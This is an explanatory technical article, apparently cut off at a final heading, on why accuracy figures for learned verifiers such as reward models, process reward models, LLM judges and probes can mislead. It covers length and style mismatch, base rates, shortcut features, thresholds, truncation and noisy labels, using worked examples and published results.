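# Length and style mismatch in the evaluation of learned verifiers

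## What is a learned verifier, and what does its accuracy figure measure?

A learned verifier is a trained model that judges whether another model's output is, for example, correct, helpful or safe. Developers of language models rely on verifiers because nobody can read millions of outputs by hand. They usually summarize a verifier's quality with one number, its accuracy on a fixed set of test examples. That figure describes only those examples, and it may not hold when the verifier judges texts that are ten or a hundred times longer, or that a different model wrote in a different style.

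The verifier judges the output of a model called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. The text a policy writes for one prompt is called a response. Many policies now write out their step-by-step working in a long reasoning trace before the final answer, and the trace counts as part of the response wherever the verifier sees it. Language models read and write text in tokens, often a word or part of one, so researchers measure length in tokens.

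Many verifiers are not learned. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a string comparison for some tasks and a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent for others. For coding problems, it runs the policy's program on test cases. It uses a language model only where correct answers can take many forms. On such tasks, fixed rules often reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *VerifyBench*. There is no fixed rule for checking an essay or a piece of advice.

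A verdict has three uses. In evaluation, it goes into a score for the policy, such as the share of exam questions the policy gets right. In selection, the policy writes several responses to one prompt and the verifier picks among them. Picking the highest-scoring of N responses is called best-of-N selection. In training, the verdict is the reward, and the training procedure makes highly scored responses more likely.

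The same error rate causes different problems in evaluation, selection and training. In evaluation, a verifier that wrongly approves as many responses as it wrongly rejects still produces the right score. In selection, a single bad response with a very high score can spoil the result. During training, the policy changes in response to the verdicts, so the verifier sees different texts at the end than at the start. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a final evaluation is circular if it uses the same family of judges that supplied the training reward. A different judge or a set of human labels is more credible.

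### The main kinds of verifier

One trigonometry problem is enough to show how the main kinds differ. The task is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, print a solution by a small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. It starts from the fact that the cosine repeats every 360° and correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Its third step then equates cos 208° with cos(180° − 208°), which gets the sign wrong, and from there the solution heads for 28. The right answer is 152. (The verifier scores in the next paragraphs are invented, to show the format.)

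A reward model reads the problem and the response and returns a single number. It might return −1.7 for the faulty cosine solution and 2.4 for a sound solution ending in 152. The scale is arbitrary, so the scores are meaningful only when compared. Developers often train reward models on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. The verifier is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces the score, a design that *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) calls a sequence classifier.

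A process reward model scores every step of a solution. Its output for the cosine solution might be 0.98, 0.96, 0.07 and so on, with the drop at the third step marking the error. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) contrasts this with an outcome reward model, which gives the entire solution one score, based especially on the final answer.

An LLM judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text, with or without written reasoning. The judge in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and must reply YES or NO. Given the cosine problem, the reference answer "152" and the policy's answer "28", it should reply NO. Other judges work without a reference answer, or read several responses and name the best. The distinction between LLM judges and reward models is blurry.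 *RewardBench* (2024), an early test collection for reward models, proposes the term "generative reward modeling" for cases where a judge's verdicts feed into training, and keeps "LLM-as-a-judge" for the general practice.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, meaning the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Let $h$ be the list of activations at the last token of the response. A linear probe computes

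$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled examples. For the cosine solution the input would be a few thousand numbers, and the output might be 0.12, the estimated probability that the solution is correct.

### Accuracy measures and their chance levels

Single-response accuracy is the share of responses on which the verifier's verdict matches the true label. Whether a given accuracy is good depends on the share of correct responses in the test set. In the collection by Li and colleagues, 45% of the 4,000 responses are correct, so a verifier that rejects every response has an accuracy of 55%.

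Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem. Each test item holds a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and the verifier succeeds if it scores the better one higher, so guessing yields 50%. *RewardBench* uses this format. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, considered a single comparison insufficient and built RewardMATH, where each problem comes with one correct and nine incorrect solutions. The verifier succeeds only if the correct solution outscores all nine, so guessing yields 10%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) converts the same data back to the easier pairwise format by keeping one randomly drawn incorrect solution per problem, so guessing again yields 50%.

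Neither of these figures can be calculated from the other. A verifier that ranks the correct solution above a randomly drawn incorrect one 90% of the time could score 90% or 10% in the one-in-ten format, depending on how its errors are distributed. It scores 90% if all nine incorrect solutions beat the correct one on one problem in ten and none does on the others. It scores 10%, the same as guessing, if exactly one incorrect solution beats the correct one on nine problems in ten and none does on the others. The nine comparisons on a problem all involve the same correct solution, so they can't be assumed to be independent, as they would have to be to estimate the score by raising 0.9 to the ninth power, which gives 39%.

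Some headline figures combine test formats with different chance accuracies. Huang and colleagues compare one good response with three worse ones in most of their benchmark, where guessing would score 25%, but use pairs for the reasoning part, where guessing would score 50%. They then average the parts.

For step-level judging, Zheng and colleagues require the verifier to name the earliest faulty step or to declare that there is none. They compute the accuracy $a$ on solutions that contain an error and the accuracy $b$ on solutions that do not, and combine them as

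$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. A verifier that declares every solution sound has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so its F1 is 0, although the plain average would be 50%. With 40% and 90% the F1 is 55%. The chance level varies with the number of steps: on eight-step solutions there are nine possible replies, and uniform guessing gives 11%. Spotting a wrong final answer and finding a wrong step are different abilities, which is why *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* wants a step-level score beside outcome accuracy.

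Precision and recall are another way to separate a verifier's errors. Precision is the share of approved responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier approves. Recall depends only on how the verifier treats correct responses. Precision also depends on how many of the responses it was given are correct, which is easy to overlook. In much of the literature, F1 means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but some papers define it differently.

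Suppose a verifier is right on 90% of correct responses and on 90% of incorrect ones, and it judges 1,000 responses. If half are correct, it approves 450 of the 500 correct responses and 50 of the 500 incorrect ones. Of its 500 approvals 450 are deserved, a precision of 90%. Now suppose only one response in ten is correct. It approves 90 of the 100 correct responses, and also 90 of the 900 incorrect ones. Precision is 50%. The verifier is the same, and its accuracy and recall are still 90%, but half of what it approves is wrong. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of correct responses, $t$ the share of correct responses that the verifier approves and $f$ the share of incorrect responses that it approves,

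$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Benchmark builders prefer a balanced mix, and Zheng and colleagues deliberately took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Real policies do not produce this balance on hard problems. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), by Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 20,059 of 78,080 responses to mathematics problems, about 26%, reached the right answer. At that rate, the verifier in the example would have a precision of 76%.

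### Three lengths

A claim that a verifier struggles with "long" inputs can refer to the response it judges, the context it must check that response against, or the reasoning it writes before its verdict. These lengths can differ greatly within one task. A judge that checks a one-paragraph summary of a 300-page report has a short response and a long context. In the collection by Li and colleagues, questions average 186 tokens and responses average 4,553. The verifier may write at most 8 tokens in one setting of that study, whereas two of the judges that Taşaltı and colleagues used averaged 3,500 and 7,900 tokens per verdict.

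The length of a policy's output can also differ from the length of the verifier's input. Li and colleagues test verifiers both on the full response and on the final answer alone. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, the judge is not given the reasoning trace, to avoid bias. If a policy starts writing traces twice as long, the input to such a judge barely changes. The relevant length for comparing a test set with actual use is therefore the length of the verifier's input.

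### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a verifier and the data it processes in deployment. If $x$ is the text given to the verifier and $y$ is the true label, the shift can affect the inputs ($P(x)$), the share of correct responses ($P(y)$), or the relation between text and label ($P(y \mid x)$).

Length and style are properties of the inputs, as are topic and authorship. *AceMath* (2024) reports that in the mathematics part of *RewardBench*, people wrote the correct solutions and a model wrote the incorrect ones. Human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones, so a verifier used only on model output will rarely see solutions like the correct ones in that test.

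The share of correct responses changed in the base-rate example. This can happen even when the task stays the same, because a policy that improves during training answers correctly more often.

The relation between text and label changes when the same text should get a different label. A solution with a faulty step that still reaches the right final answer is correct by the answer key but faulty by the standard of Zheng and colleagues. In a looser sense, the relation also changes when each text keeps its label but a cue, such as a right final answer, stops being a reliable sign of sound reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 51.8% for the olympiad-level Omni-MATH.

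These shifts tend to occur together. The Omni-MATH solutions are also longer, averaging about seven to nine steps compared with five for GSM8K, and harder problems usually lower the share of correct answers. When accuracy differs between two such sets, length is only one of several possible causes.

### How long the texts are

According to Huang and colleagues, reward-model benchmarks traditionally use responses of tens to hundreds of tokens, so they built a benchmark with longer ones. Reasoning traces are far longer than those traditional responses. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a collection of such traces.

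| Source of the count | Texts | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, on earlier benchmarks | Responses in reward-model tests | Tens to hundreds |
| He and colleagues | Traces from reasoning models of 2024–25 | Mean 4,418; range 180 to 13,246 |
| Li and colleagues | Responses by QwQ-32B, a 2025 reasoning model | Mean 4,553 |
| Huang and colleagues, own benchmark | Better / worse responses, all tasks | Mean 3,208 / 2,741 |
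| Huang and colleagues, own benchmark | Better / worse responses, reasoning only | Mean 6,182 / 5,878 |
| Taşaltı and colleagues | Traces from Qwen3.5 models of 2026, school exams | Median 3,700 |
| Taşaltı and colleagues | The same models, four competition sets | Medians 12,000 to 24,000 |

The competition medians are more than ten times the length of anything in the "hundreds", and they probably understate how long traces get, because they come from small models (4 and 9 billion parameters) and cover only correct solutions that finished within the token limit. The limit was 65,536 tokens on the English competition problems, and between 9% and 18% of all attempts reached it.

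## How can test data of the wrong length give a wrong accuracy figure?

An accuracy figure is an average over the responses in a test set, so it depends on how many of them are short and how many are long. The dependence is easy to write down. Sort the responses into length bins, which are ranges of token length such as "under 1,000 tokens". If $p_b$ is the share of responses in bin $b$ and $a_b$ is the verifier's accuracy on them, the overall accuracy is

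$$A = \sum_b p_b \, a_b$$

Both the shares and the accuracies can differ between the test and actual use. Subtracting one sum from the other, and adding and subtracting $\sum_b p_b^{\text{use}} a_b^{\text{test}}$, gives

$$A^{\text{test}} - A^{\text{use}} = \underbrace{\sum_b (p_b^{\text{test}} - p_b^{\text{use}})\, a_b^{\text{test}}}_{\text{composition}} + \underbrace{\sum_b p_b^{\text{use}} (a_b^{\text{test}} - a_b^{\text{use}})}_{\text{within-bin}}$$

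The composition term is the gap there would be if only the mix of lengths changed between test and use, and the verifier's accuracy at each length stayed the same. The within-bin term is the accuracy lost between test and use on responses of the same length.

This kind of split is much older than language models. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to explain differences between groups, such as wage gaps. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) split the rise in a model's average loss into the same two terms, but they condition on all the input features, whereas length bins condition on length alone. The within-bin term therefore combines every difference the bins don't capture, including style, difficulty, source, the share of correct responses,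 and differences in length inside a wide bin, so a large value doesn't identify a cause.

The split is also not unique. Weighting the composition term by the accuracies in use and the within-bin term by the test shares changes the two parts but not their total. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles this by comparing the two error rates on one common, intermediate distribution of inputs. An empty bin is a worse problem. If no test response is longer than 10,000 tokens, the test accuracy for that bin is undefined and cannot be calculated from the other bins.

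### A worked example with two verifiers

This example uses invented numbers. Verifiers A and B are both less accurate on longer responses, but A's accuracy drops much more. The test set contains mostly short responses, but the policy in use writes mostly long ones.

| | Short | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the test set | 80% | 15% | 5% | |
| Share in use | 10% | 30% | 60% | |
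| Accuracy of A | 95% | 80% | 60% | 91.0% in the test, 69.5% in use |
| Accuracy of B | 88% | 84% | 78% | 86.9% in the test, 80.8% in use |

A's gap of 21.5 points comes entirely from the difference in length mix (0.70 × 95 − 0.15 × 80 − 0.55 × 60 = 21.5). B's gap is 6.1 points. A is ahead of B by 7 points on short responses but behind by 4 on medium ones and 18 on long ones, so it is 4.1 points ahead on the test mix and 11.3 points behind on the mix in use. A developer who chose the verifier with the better test score would therefore choose A, which is less accurate in use, even though every figure in the test was correct.

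The test also measures accuracy least precisely on long responses, which have a weight of 5% in the test figure but 60% in the accuracy in use. If the test has 1,000 responses, only 50 are long, and an accuracy of 60% on 50 responses has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Suppose the long responses in use are also in a style unfamiliar to A, which lowers its accuracy on them from 60% to 50%. The within-bin term is then 0.60 × 10 = 6 points, the accuracy in use falls to 63.5%, and the total gap is 27.5 points.

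The two terms can also have opposite signs. The examples in a test set can be too short and, at each length, too hard, so the errors partly cancel. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of a good match. Singh and colleagues give a medical example in which a model that predicts hospital readmissions is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. The difference may look harmless even if accuracy has dropped a lot for some group of patients.

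### Accuracy and the share of correct responses

Accuracy can vary with length even if the verifier judges long responses just as well as short ones. With the symbols of the precision formula above, but now for each bin, accuracy is

$$a_b = \pi_b t_b + (1 - \pi_b)(1 - f_b)$$

where $\pi_b$ is again the share of correct responses, and $t_b$ and $f_b$ are the approval rates for correct and incorrect ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates its method with a judge that approves 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones. If 80% of short responses are correct, this judge is 86% accurate on them. If only 20% of long responses are correct, it is 74% accurate on those. The judge itself has not become worse at anything.

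A falling curve of accuracy against length is thus ambiguous without separate values for $t_b$ and $f_b$. The within-bin term is also ambiguous without them, because a stronger policy will get more of its long responses right than the policy that wrote the test set.

### Length as a shortcut

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't what makes a response correct. Length can be a shortcut. For example, a verifier might accept every short response and reject all others, regardless of content. If 80% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones are short, its accuracy is 80%. If correct and incorrect responses have the same distribution of lengths and half of all responses are correct, its accuracy is 50%.

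A rule that accepts short responses and rejects long ones would do well on real reasoning traces. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports on two small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and leaving out problems on which all ten were right or all ten wrong. On the same problem, incorrect responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer than correct ones for one model and 5,910 tokens longer for the other. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) finds the same tendency in Qwen3-8B on three sets of problems. It also finds that training the model to reason concisely shortened both its correct and incorrect traces, so a rule with a fixed cut-off would then accept more of both.

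Binning by length doesn't expose the rule of accepting every short response and rejecting every long one. Suppose again that half of all responses are correct, with 80% of short responses correct and 80% of long ones incorrect. The rule is then 80% accurate in both bins, so it looks like a verifier unaffected by length. If the policy in use writes correct and incorrect responses of equal length, accuracy drops to 50% in both bins. When half the responses are short in both settings, the composition term is zero and the within-bin term is the full 30 points. Measuring acceptance rates separately for correct and incorrect responses would have revealed the rule, since it accepts 100% of incorrect short responses.

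Trained verifiers can have the opposite preference. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened the steps of existing solutions without changing their meaning or correctness, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite the steps more wordily. Process reward models consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. Because only the wording changed, this is better evidence of a shortcut than a correlation between length and score. The finding concerns the length of steps, not of whole responses. Such a bias raises a verifier's accuracy on a test set where the correct solutions have wordier steps, and lowers it where the incorrect solutions do.

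Length is sometimes a weak cue. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used length alone to predict which answers of about 740 tokens contained many unsupported facts. The AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn bad answer ranks above a randomly drawn good one, was at most 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Errors that accumulate

A chain of steps is correct only if every step is. If each step fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, a chain of $N$ steps is correct with probability

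$$(1 - \varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves. At 99% per step, this leaves 90% over 10 steps and 37% over 100. Applied to the policy's own steps, the formula says that longer responses are less often correct, which lowers $\pi_b$.

The same formula applies to a verifier that checks a solution step by step. If it wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, it accepts 90% of fully correct 10-step solutions but only 37% of fully correct 100-step ones. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls such a wrongful rejection an over-critical mistake, and accepting a faulty solution an under-critical one. Only over-critical mistakes accumulate with length. Suppose each incorrect solution has one bad step, which the verifier misses 40% of the time. To accept the solution, the verifier must miss the bad step and pass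 every sound one. It therefore rejects 63% of incorrect 10-step solutions and 85% of incorrect 100-step ones, in many cases because it wrongly rejected a sound step.

The effect of solution length on overall accuracy depends on what share of the solutions are correct. If half are correct, accuracy falls from 77% at 10 steps to 61% at 100. If a quarter are correct, it rises from 70% to 73%, even though the verifier rejects most of the correct solutions at 100 steps.

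*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) tests the formula on a real verifier. At each branch of a search, the verifier decides whether to go on or turn back. Wrongly turning back cuts off a route to the solution. If the search is exhaustive, wrongly going on only adds search time. The chance that a given route to the solution survives $M$ branch points is $(1-\alpha)^M$, where $\alpha$ is the rate of wrongly turning back. On one set of logic problems, a version of the formula that allows for several routes closely fitted the measured solve rates ($R^2 = 0.996$).

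The 37% figure rests on a weak assumption, that errors at different steps are independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured models on repetitive tasks with one correct output per step. Accuracy was almost perfect for short sequences, then fell to zero around a certain length, faster than the formula predicts, because earlier steps raised the error rate of later ones. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) argue for a slower decline. They read earlier measurements as showing that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, so errors concentrate at a few decision points and don't build up with every token.

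Human grading of difficult mathematics suggests that errors cluster within solutions. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. That is still more than independent errors would produce. Solutions in the collection average about nine steps, and nine independent steps at 55% each would all be right only 0.5% of the time, or in less than one solution out of 72. These three works are about models that write solutions, and a verifier's mistakes may cluster differently, so the 37% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

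### How a verifier combines many scores into one

A verdict on a whole response requires combining a process reward model's step scores or a probe's token scores. Most ways of combining them are sensitive to the response's length.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplies the verifier's probabilities that each step is correct to get the probability that every step is correct. A sound solution with 0.99 at every step then scores 0.90 if it has 10 steps and 0.37 if it has 100. With a cut-off of 0.5, the verifier accepts the short solution and rejects the long one.

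The geometric mean, the $N$-th root of the product, removes this penalty, so both solutions score 0.99. But a single faulty step lowers the geometric mean less in a longer solution. Suppose one step scores 0.07, like the faulty step in the cosine solution, and all the others score 0.98. The geometric mean is 0.75 for 10 steps and 0.95 for 100. The longer solution is just as wrong, but it scores almost as high as a flawless solution whose steps all score 0.98.

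In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) measured how the choice between the product and the geometric mean affects best-of-N selection. Zheng deleted a step from one solution, rescored it and substituted it for another of the 32 candidates. Averaged over seven scoring models and two sets of problems, the deletion changed the selected solution 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. But with the original candidates and one widely used scorer, accuracy hardly depended on the rule. Both rules selected a correct answer on 447 of 500 grade-school problems, and on 500 harder problems the product selected 372 correct answers and the geometric mean 369. A rule can be sensitive to length without noticeably lowering accuracy when all the candidates answer the same problem and have similar lengths.

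Taking the maximum is the usual remedy for dilution. If a probe gives each token a suspicion score, the highest score counts as much in a text of 20,000 tokens as in one of 200. But longer texts then raise more false alarms, because every harmless passage is another chance to cross the threshold. If each passage does so with probability 0.1%, independently, a harmless text of 100 passages triggers an alarm 10% of the time and one of 1,000 passages 63% of the time. Both failures occur in practice. On very long prompts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a mean-based probe missed 99% of attacks, while one maximum-based probe raised an alarm on 82% of harmless inputs. At moderate lengths the choice matters less. On the 740-token answers in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, the maximum did better than the mean for one model and equally well for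 another.

### Thresholds that fit only one length

A verifier that outputs a score needs a threshold to turn it into a verdict, and developers choose the threshold using the data they have. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) analyze how that threshold performs on texts of a different length from that data. They study detectors of AI-generated text, which average a number over all tokens and flag a text if the average is too high. A probe that averages over tokens has the same structure, so the same algebra applies.

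An average over few tokens varies more than an average over many. Let a threshold give a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ at length $n_0$. If the typical score of harmless text does not change with length, the false-alarm rate at length $n$ is approximately

$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that it exceeds with probability $\alpha$, about 2.33 for 1%. A 1% rate becomes 5.0% at half the length and 12.2% at a quarter.

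Verifiers are usually tested on short texts and then used on longer ones. The formula then gives a false-alarm rate of 0.05% at twice the length, which looks like an improvement. But a threshold chosen on short texts is high to allow for noise, and if bad text scores below it on average, the verifier becomes more likely to miss bad text as length increases. In the simulation by Janga and Zhan, harmless tokens score 0 on average and bad ones 0.25. A threshold set for 1% false alarms at 20 tokens catches about 7% of bad texts of that length and practically none at 200 tokens. A threshold set at 200 tokens would catch about 60% of bad texts of that length.

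If the typical score changes with length, the false-alarm rate can shift in the opposite direction. When thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate at 200 tokens were applied at 10 tokens, the rate rose to 29.4% for Binoculars, a detector whose average score on human text is the same at every length. It fell to 1.0% for a detector based on log-likelihood, whose average score on human text drops as texts get shorter. The direction of the error therefore can't be predicted from the lengths alone. Using a separate threshold for each length kept the average rate at 5% for all the detectors, but the tests stopped at 200 tokens.

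For long reasoning traces, He and colleagues considered thresholds from other step-level datasets unreliable. They marked a section of a trace as faulty if its score was more than one standard deviation below the mean of all scores. When they instead marked the sections with the lowest 5% of scores, the F1 of one process reward model rose from 29 to 46. The model and the traces were the same, so the choice of threshold can greatly affect F1.

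### Truncation

Every verifier has a maximum input length, and software often cuts off the excess without a warning. Suppose the limit is 4,096 tokens and a single faulty step is equally likely to fall anywhere in the response. The verifier's input includes the faulty step in every response below the limit, but in only one out of four responses of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy measured on short responses does not reflect this problem. On the competition problems of Taşaltı and colleagues, such a verifier would receive at most about a third of a typical trace.

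Assuming that errors are equally likely at every position is a simplification, since errors in *Hard2Verify* tend to appear in the middle of a solution. The effect of truncation also depends on which end the software removes. If it cuts the end, the final answer is lost, and the verifier may reject a good response as unfinished. If it cuts the beginning, the answer remains without its derivation, so the verifier checks the conclusion instead of the reasoning.

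### When matching lengths is unnecessary

If the verifier's accuracy is the same in every length bin, the composition term is zero whatever the two mixes of lengths are, because the differences in shares add up to zero. If the accuracy in each bin is also the same in use as in the test, the whole gap is zero, and a test set of short examples gives the right figure. A judge that sees only the final answer, not the reasoning trace, comes close to this case.

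Equal accuracy across bins is not enough by itself. The "accept if short" rule was 80% accurate in both bins, but its accuracy still fell sharply in use. The second condition, that accuracy within each bin stays the same in use, rules out a shortcut whose relation to correctness changes between test and use.

Accuracy need not be perfectly constant, either. The size of the composition term is at most

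$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b \left|p_b^{\text{test}} - p_b^{\text{use}}\right| \times \left(\max_b a_b^{\text{test}} - \min_b a_b^{\text{test}}\right)$$

In the worked example, the first factor is 0.7. Accuracy varies across lengths by 35 points for A and 10 for B, and multiplying these ranges by 0.7 gives bounds of 24.5 and 7 points, not far above the actual gaps of 21.5 and 6.1. A developer who knows that accuracy varies by only 2 points across lengths can ignore even a severe length mismatch. A developer can also rank two verifiers correctly on mismatched data if the difference in their accuracy is the same at every length.

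### When matching lengths is not enough

Whether the developer collects new responses or reweights the old ones, matching the shares removes the composition term but leaves the within-bin term unchanged.

Janga and Zhan set one threshold for texts of exactly 50 tokens, pooled from three sources. The log-likelihood detector then raised false alarms on 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages, so the kind of text alone changed the error rate by a factor of 16. Using one threshold for a wide range of lengths adds further error. With a single threshold for all texts of 10 to 100 tokens, the false-alarm rate of Binoculars fell from 10.6% for the shortest texts to 1.4% for the longest.

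Matching lengths does not remove other cues. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sorted reasoning traces into length bins and counted how often the model abandoned a line of reasoning and went back. In almost all cases, correct traces contained less backtracking than incorrect ones of comparable length. A verifier could learn to count phrases such as "wait" and pass a length-matched test, but it would fail on a policy that habitually double-checks its work.

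Responses of the same length can also come from problems of different difficulty, depending on the policy. In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, responses get longer as problems get harder, and the trained models write less than the base model even on the hard ones. A trace of 5,000 tokens may therefore be a concise model's attempt at a hard problem or a wordy model's answer to an easy one. Putting both in one length bin mixes problems of different difficulty and responses with different rates of correctness. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly advises that anyone who estimates a judge's error rates on several models' responses must justify applying those rates to each model. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead.

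## Can a verifier score well on a benchmark without checking the content?

A verifier can score well on a benchmark without checking the content. On one published test set of mathematical proofs, a rule based on one word and three hyphens is more accurate than GPT-4.1. Like the "accept if short" rule, it works because a surface feature happens to correlate with the correct label.

### One word and three hyphens

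The Open Proof Corpus contains proofs that language models wrote for competition problems and people marked as correct or incorrect. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tries two very simple methods on the corpus's 292 test proofs.

A small classifier labeled 75.34% of the proofs correctly. It used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to turn each problem and its proof into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes a text, and a two-layer network to predict the label from those numbers. A fixed rule labeled 65.07% correctly. It labels a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it labels the proof correct if the proof contains "---" and incorrect if it doesn't.

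| Judge | Accuracy on the test proofs |
|---|---|
| Human labellers (estimate) | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model in the comparison | 85.4% |
| Embedding classifier | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% |
| "Triangle" and "---" rule | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% |
| Baseline | 53.2% |

(The baseline is presumably the score for always giving the more common answer.)

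The rule works because a proof's label correlates with its topic and its author, and both can be inferred from the text without checking the logic. Language models often got geometry wrong, so rejecting every proof about triangles was usually right. OpenAI's reasoning models put "---" between the sections of a proof, and they also wrote more correct proofs than the other models did.

The rule's lead over GPT-4.1 is 3.7 points, or about 11 proofs, which could be chance in a test of this size. Its lead over the baseline is 12 points, about four standard errors, which is much less likely to be chance. The classifier result is less clear-cut, because the classifier learned from labelled proofs, whereas most of the language models had no such training, and an embedding may carry a little information about whether an argument is coherent. Still, the classifier beat five of the twelve language models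 in the comparison using a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding, which nobody would expect to check an olympiad proof.

### Noisy labels limit the top scores

Some of the human labels are wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that a labeller is right on 90.4% of these proofs. When they took the majority of eight verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it agreed with the labels on 87.67%, or about eight fewer proofs.

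If $h$ is the accuracy of the labels and $q$ the true accuracy of the verifier, and their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$A = qh + (1-q)(1-h)$$

With $h = 0.904$, a perfect verifier scores 90.4%. A measured score of 87.67% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 97%, with a range of 94% to 99% at one standard error. The test can therefore distinguish a weak verifier from a strong one, but it can barely distinguish two strong ones. A verifier could reliably exceed 90.4% only by repeating the labellers' mistakes.

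### A balanced set as a check

Mahdavi and colleagues built a second test to find out whether judges were checking the mathematics. It used 19 hard competition problems with whole-number answers. Two models wrote solutions, and for each problem the researchers kept equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. If a rule approves solutions based only on their topic or on which model wrote them, half of the solutions it approves will be wrong, giving it the 50% precision expected from chance.

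They used this set to test a judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, before and after training. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its verdict on a proof from the corpus matched the human label. The other test in the table below consists of 204 proofs from three olympiad-style competitions of 2025, of which at most about one in six are correct.

| Judge | Precision, competition proofs | Recall, competition proofs | Precision, final answers | Recall, final answers |
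|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| After training | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Untrained, with a stricter prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

Precision more than doubled on the competition proofs, which makes the training look like a large success. But precision on final answers rose by 2 points, which is within the noise, and recall fell sharply.

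After training, the judge approved about three quarters fewer incorrect solutions on both tests. It approved only 5% fewer correct solutions on the competition proofs, but three quarters fewer on the final-answer set, where it had become stricter without getting better at telling right from wrong. An untrained model prompted to demand rigour at every step produced nearly the same numbers (last row of the table), which supports this reading. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the training taught the judge to recognize a bad style of proof, such as one with missing justifications, and improved its calibration.

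Another possible reason for the good result on the competition proofs is that Gemini wrote most of the correct ones, so authorship may be a cue there too.

The low recall on final answers is partly defensible, because a strict judge should reject a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty argument. But strictness doesn't explain why 37% of the solutions the judge approved had a wrong final answer. Higher precision was possible, since GPT-OSS-120B reached 86% with the original prompt. The smaller judge may have been unable to solve these problems, which would leave it with little besides style to judge by.

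Balancing by problem and author does not remove length as a cue. *ShorterBetter* found that incorrect responses were thousands of tokens longer than correct ones even when one model answered one problem. Mahdavi and colleagues give a single fact about the length of their proofs. They removed every proof over 10,000 tokens from all their datasets, because all of these were incorrect. In the unfiltered data, then, rejecting anything over 10,000 tokens never failed. They don't say how many proofs this affected or whether length still predicts the label among the rest. (The token averages in their appendix appear to be for the judges' own output.)

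A verifier can also have high accuracy when all of its approvals are wrong. The same researchers asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs by GPT-OSS-120B on two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 approved seven, which gave it an accuracy of 85%. Rejecting every proof would have scored 100%.

### A verifier may ignore an available shortcut

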